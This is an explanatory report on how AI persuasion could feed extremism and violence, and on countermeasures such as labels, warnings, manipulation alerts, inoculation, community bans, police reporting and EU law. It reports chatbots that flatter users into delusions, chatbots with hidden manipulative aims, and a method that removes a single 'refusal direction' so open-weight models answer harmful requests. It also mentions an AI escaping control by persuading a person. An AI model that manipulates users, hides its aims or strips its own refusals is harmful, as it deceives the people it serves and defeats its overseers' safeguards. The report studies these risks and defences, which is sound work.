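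*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) notes that friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, because people spend so much more time with them. Political campaigns cannot give voters that much personal attention, but an AI companion can provide it for years. Barnes compares the possible effect to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse, except that someone else would control the opinions. If people came to fear manipulation by their opponents' AI, they might let their children talk only to AI that shared the family's views. Society could then split into groups that cannot cooperate, or settle into permanent authoritarian rule.

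Barnes estimated the chance that various systems would be technically possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods:

| System | Chance |
|---|---|
| A companion that about half of users bond with, and that influences them as a partner would | 30% |
| An assistant that about half of users trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check | 30% |
| An AI that about half of people trust above other sources, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |

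Barnes calls these "very made-up numbers", and they concern what AI could do rather than whether it would cause a disaster. Part of the argument has held up well, since AI companions now have tens of millions of users. The idea that AI's influence steadily deepens as people spend more time with it has less support. The three-week experiment with flattering chatbots found no such effect on users' certainty, though those chatbots were not promoting an ideology.

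Neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes explains in detail how hardened opinions would turn into killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and co-authors, explains more of that step. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty combined with hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means. The essay counts 116 intentional mass killings since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68%, and the essay names fanaticism as a major cause of eight of those ten. When a few events cause most of the deaths, the typical death toll is a poor guide to the risk, because a slightly higher chance of one enormous atrocity could outweigh a large increase in small attacks.

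The essay acknowledges that many of its classifications are debatable. Like most research on hate radio, it leaves out cases that never led to mass killing. Totalitarian governments account for 60% of the deaths from mass violence in its data, and democracies for less than 3%. This suggests that fanatics are most dangerous when they control a state, and that AI's help to a movement already in power may matter more than the number of scattered converts it wins. The essay also lists weaknesses of fanatical movements, such as poor judgement about facts and difficulty in forming coalitions. A capable AI might make up for the poor judgement if its owners were willing to be corrected.

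### Whether people are easy to fool

The cognitive scientist Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are much less gullible than the case for alarm requires. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, he says in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they would have evolved to stop listening. In his view, people can safely rely on what others tell them only because they are good at checking who deserves trust, and the usual mistake today is to reject true information. Vaccine sceptics, for example, have nearly always heard the accurate account and dismissed it.

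Mercier also doubts that people hold strange beliefs in the way they hold ordinary ones. Employees who discover that their employer has committed a crime tend to keep quiet out of fear. People who claim that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 do so in public, and do not behave as if the agency might kill them for it. If many false beliefs are held in this way, a chatbot could spread them widely and cause little violence. However, some believers do act on their beliefs, and a movement may need only a few who do.

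*Book Review*, on the site Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are not especially gullible but finds it much less convincing that deception is therefore rare and unsuccessful. Human vigilance may also be a weaker defence against a chatbot than against a poster or a broadcast. Mercier says people are stubborn about mass-media messages partly because they cannot argue with the sender, but that they do change their minds when someone gives them a good argument. People can argue with a chatbot, and it can produce what looks like a good argument for almost anything.

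Simon and Altay support Mercier's view with evidence from elections. A review of 40 field experiments in the United States estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. In another study, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The campaign had only small effects on turnout, so repetition alone does not seem to overcome people's resistance.

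These results are strong evidence that advertisements don't easily persuade large numbers of people, though people give most advertisements little attention but spend several minutes with a chatbot. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also suggests that language models may persuade better when what they argue is true. That now looks less reassuring, because chatbots have since promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them. The paper also reports that only 27% of people in an eight-country survey trusted AI for political news and only 7% used it for that, but it predicts that trust will grow as the models become more accurate.

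### Demand, rival campaigns and the susceptible few

AI can produce false stories in almost unlimited numbers, but Simon and Altay doubt that people want more of them. The internet already has plenty, and most go unnoticed. The people who read a lot of misinformation are mostly a small group who look for it, so adding more should change little unless people want false stories they can't already find.

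This is a good answer to the fear that AI content will flood the public with lies, but a weaker one to the fear of private conversations, in which the user seeks out the material. Someone who half believes in a plot against him may find only general articles online, while a chatbot can explain how the plot involves his own neighbours. The small group who seek out such material probably also includes many of the people most likely to become violent.

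Equally good chatbots on rival sides may cancel out each other's effects on votes, but not on action. If each side in the worked example mobilised 64,000 people, there would be 128,000 more activists, and some would meet on the same streets. Each side might also see the other's new activity as a threat and prepare to fight. Competition between chatbots therefore protects elections better than it protects communal peace, and neither has this protection in a country where the government controls every chatbot.

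The averages in the advertising studies, like those in studies of recommendation feeds, may also hide larger effects on a few vulnerable people. But a few isolated people would still need powerful weapons or many followers to cause a catastrophe, so the argument still needs evidence about the later links.

Simon and Altay limit their argument to elections in broadly democratic countries, so it does not rule out a serious risk elsewhere. They also say that democracy faces more serious threats from attacks on journalists, intimidation of election officials and the denial of voting rights. A ruling party could use AI to choose which officials to intimidate, and studies of voters' opinions would not detect this.

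### What experts think of the risk

Large surveys of experts show widespread concern. In one that Simon and Altay cite, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information, and 79% about the manipulation of public opinion. 80,000 Hours reports that the 1,400 experts, policymakers and industry leaders in a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk over the following two years, ahead of war.

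These answers measure how worried people are, not how likely they think a disaster is. People who know how to build AI are also not necessarily experts on what changes voters' minds. Simon and Altay suggest that some of the worry comes from the "third-person effect", people's tendency to think that others are more easily influenced than they are. That may explain why so many people are worried, but it does not show that they are wrong to worry.

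The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than the surveys. It finds limited systematic evidence that, outside the laboratory, AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation, and notes that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. People also have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and may hear from several sides. The report does not conclude from this that future risk will stay low. The risk could rise sharply as developers train models on what persuades people and as users grow more dependent on them, or level off because real life is less favourable to persuasion than an experiment.

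Forecasting is difficult partly because persuasion may be a step towards some other disaster. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI system that escapes human control by getting a person to help it. A forecaster could count that as a persuasion risk, a control risk or both.

The few people who have compared persuasion with other dangers from AI consider it a smaller threat, but not a negligible one. Barnes thought it was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from powerful AI systems pursuing their own goals. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would prove the more important problem. Both were personal guesses about relative importance, made before the large chatbot experiments, and neither is an estimate of the probability of mass deaths or the loss of self-government.

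## What has been tried against the risk, and how well it works

Developers can try to stop a chatbot from promoting violence by training it to refuse. The experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that this can work. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and an instruction to be truthful more than halved GPT-4o's effect. But the protection lasts only while the developer controls the model.

### Refusals and open-weight copies

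Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily alter it so that it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the files, and there is no account to suspend. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests and found that, in each, one pattern of activity largely determined whether the model refused. Removing that pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and they otherwise worked about as well as before. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism told the Southport Inquiry that AI safety is often only a thin veneer, HeadTopics reports.

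Refusal also works only if the model recognises a harmful request. A model can decline to praise a massacre, but a request to argue for lower immigration is ordinary politics, even if the user plans to read the argument to a mob. When a chatbot flatters someone into a delusion, the user may never have asked for anything the chatbot was trained to refuse.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people they are dealing with an AI is a popular legal remedy, but it seems to do little to reduce the AI's influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage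 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. The two results may be compatible, because people can rate an argument as weak and still be influenced by it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested labels in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. They moved by 6.3 points among those who saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

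The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Learning what the chatbot was trying to do gave people a reason to argue back. However, this disclosure depends on the campaign honestly describing the instructions it gave the chatbot.

A general warning may avoid that problem. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people before a conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference. The reduction was only about two points,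 because the chatbots did not change opinions much even without a warning.

The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. But Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. They don't know whether a warning would also make a chatbot less persuasive when it was correcting a false belief. If it did, a warning on every chatbot would protect people from some lies but make other false beliefs harder to correct.

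### Alerts during the conversation

Software can also monitor a conversation and warn the user of manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative replies, highlights the wording, and explains the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective among people who had the interface than among those who did not.

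This is the largest reduction in any of these trials, but every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment does not show what happens when the software wrongly flags an honest chatbot. Manipulation may also be hard to detect reliably. Shen and colleagues' study of hidden aims found that existing detection scores did not track how much people's beliefs changed.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool that runs in the browser, so it works without the chatbot owner's cooperation. Its 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or steered them towards particular choices. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations. Simple alerts at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. Neither teaching people about the tactics beforehand nor alerts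 that required a written response reduced it significantly. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People who received the simple alerts resisted manipulation more often but did not get better at identifying it. Across the study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Participants flagged flattery only 4% of the time, although it produced the highest compliance, at 77%. Asking users to report manipulation is therefore unlikely to catch much of it.

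### Teaching people to resist recruiters

Psychological inoculation shows people a weak or exaggerated form of a manipulative technique so that they recognise it later. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, tried this with a 15-minute game called *Radicalise*. The player is chief recruitment officer of the Anti-Ice Freedom Front, which wants to blow up the polar ice caps, and has to find a vulnerable person, gain their trust, isolate them from their friends and push them to commit a crime.

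One study randomly assigned 291 British adults to play either *Radicalise* or Tetris. Those who played *Radicalise* got better at spotting manipulation in invented WhatsApp messages and at recognising what makes someone vulnerable to recruiters. Braddock's *Vaccinating against hate* showed 357 Americans left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. Receiving an inoculation message beforehand made the extremist group seem less credible, and lower credibility was associated with less intention to support the group. Neither study followed people whom a recruiter had approached.

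Researchers also disagree about what inoculation teaches. A person who becomes suspicious of everything will catch more false stories but reject more true ones. Signal detection theory separates this general suspicion from real skill with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose someone labels 80% of false stories and 20% of true ones as false before training, and 90% and 35% afterwards. They catch more false stories, but d′ has hardly changed (1.68 before and 1.67 after), so they have only become more suspicious.

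*How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023) found this pattern when it reanalysed studies of two popular games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found the opposite, that games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that this analysis comes from proponents of inoculation and uses their own experiments, while a second independent study had supported the critics. The larger sample is a good reason to expect some benefit, but an independent team should try to replicate the result.

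### Removing accounts and communities

Platforms can break up an extremist community instead of preparing people to resist it, but suspending individual accounts can be frustrating. Saleh and colleagues cite research from the mid-2010s in which Islamic State supporters replaced suspended Twitter accounts almost immediately.

Closing a whole community seems to achieve more. In 2015 Reddit banned two forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, found that many members left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The study could not measure what those who left did elsewhere.

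*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed members of r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, and r/Incels to the websites each community set up after Reddit acted against it. Both new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old forums. But the language of The_Donald's users became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation. A smaller audience clearly helps against violence that depends on numbers, but these signs of radicalisation may matter more for violence by a few committed people.

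Facebook has removed the leaders of hate groups while leaving most of their audience on the site. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who worked for Facebook's owner Meta, studied six such operations. The remaining audience produced and viewed less hateful content on average. Those closest to the group reacted against the removals at first, but also became less engaged over time.

All these studies examined human communities and measured what people posted or viewed. When a platform deletes a set of accounts run entirely by AI, the operator loses no friendships and can start again the next day.

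### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms usually find covert campaigns by looking for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. If any given user has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing each of five links, the chance that one user shares all five is 1 in 10 billion (0.01⁵), so two accounts that both do it probably have something in common. But they may just belong to real activists in the same campaign group, who also share links, slogans and schedules and are therefore hard to distinguish from a covert network.

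AI makes coordinated manipulation harder to detect because a swarm of AI-run accounts can vary its wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine activism. The researchers therefore aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, but don't expect to prevent all of it. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits, and testing detectors on simulated swarms. Platforms could also offer users an optional "AI shield" that labels or hides posts from suspected swarms.

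The proposed AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, charities and international bodies. It would set common standards for evidence, share information in ways that protect privacy, and publish verified incident reports that regulators could use to justify penalties. This would address a gap, since each AI company sees only its own customers and each platform sees only its own accounts. But the observatory is still a proposal, with no record of results. It would also depend on platforms handing over data that may embarrass them, and platforms earn money from activity that fake accounts inflate.

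Schroeder and colleagues also propose denying advertising revenue to content that swarms spread and disrupting the market in fake engagement. Requiring proof that each user is human could help too, but millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents may need anonymity to stay safe. One compromise is to verify users but let them post under a pseudonym.

### Reporting users to the police

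None of these measures stops someone who has already decided to attack. AI companies sometimes see such a person's plans and must then choose whether to tell the police. Under its earlier published policy, OpenAI would report users to the police only if they posed an imminent threat to other people. It would not report users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

The account that OpenAI closed eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shootings did not meet the company's standard for reporting. On 26 February 2026, about two weeks after the shootings, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the criteria had since become more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to find a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account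 under the new criteria.

O'Leary wrote that the change had come some months earlier. Global News asked exactly when but got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI might have been able to apply the new criteria to old cases before the shootings. Canada's AI minister said the company would now review previously flagged cases, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

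The letter also disclosed that the shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. So closing the first account did not keep her off ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) keeps the words "imminent and credible risk" but describes a more flexible way of judging it. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a smaller number of serious cases are investigated in more detail. Mental health experts help with difficult cases.

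Screening users' conversations for planned attacks invades the privacy of many innocent people, largely because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and that an automated system flags 90% of them but only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 innocent people. Staff would have to read private conversations from all of them, and anyone they mistakenly reported could have armed police sent to their door. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more attackers but expose more innocent people.

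OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it passes on very few cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation in the first half of the year, but abusive images are much easier to identify than an intention to kill. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* says YouTube told the Southport Inquiry that reporting all the hate speech it removes would leave the authorities "inundated".

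A report also helps only if someone acts on it. The Southport killer had been referred three times to Prevent, the British programme meant to keep people from becoming terrorists, and the inquiry found that he could and should have been stopped. The number of referrals therefore does not measure how many attacks the referrals stopped.

The law is unsettled on whether AI companies must warn police. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that the company should have done so. No court has applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police, which the company denies, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

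In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) favours requiring companies to be more open about their practices over requiring them to report more users to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, objects that restricting access to chatbots would leave unclear what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. A clear duty would settle that, but companies afraid of lawsuits could report people on weak evidence. Some users might then stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help, or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

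### How AI companies classify the risk

Developers also disagree about whether persuasion is a danger they should test for before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework because they could cause severe harm. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

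In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

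There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach. A model that can explain a policy clearly can also argue for it, so a developer cannot remove persuasive ability without making the model less useful. The harm also depends heavily on who uses the model and how many people they reach, which a test before release cannot measure. But investigations of misuse start only once a campaign is under way, and they miss misuse of open-weight models entirely. A threshold at least commits the company to measuring persuasive ability before release.

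Such a threshold still needs to be tested on the people most at risk. Most participants in the trials of warnings and alerts were members of the general public, many of them recruited through paid survey sites. Someone who believes that a chatbot is his conscious wife, as Jonathan Gavalas allegedly did, may ignore a reminder that it is an AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its slanted advice. A safeguard could therefore work well on average but fail the users who most need it.

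### European law and political speech

The European Union's AI Act regulates manipulation in several ways.

| Rule | What it does | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Binding since February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI | Binding since August 2026 |
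| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that makers of the most capable models should assess and reduce | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties |

Article 5 covers a technique only if it seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or threatens significant harm. A companion chatbot that deceived a user into attacking someone might meet those conditions, but a campaign chatbot that changed votes with a long list of accurate facts almost certainly would not. Article 50 applies to ordinary chatbots, but it requires the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the British experiment.

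The high bar protects political speech. Politicians routinely frighten voters and blame their opponents, and a ban on every appeal to fear would let officials decide which campaigns were legitimate. Requiring campaigns to disclose their chatbots' instructions would restrict speech less, because they could still make any argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points to the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. But participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it. Without audits, disclosure could therefore put honest campaigns at a disadvantage against those that lie about their instructions.

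Rules against manipulative information offer the least protection when the government enforcing them is also running the campaign. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of such information and may not want to restrict tools that help them. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, or use official counter-propaganda to suppress dissent.
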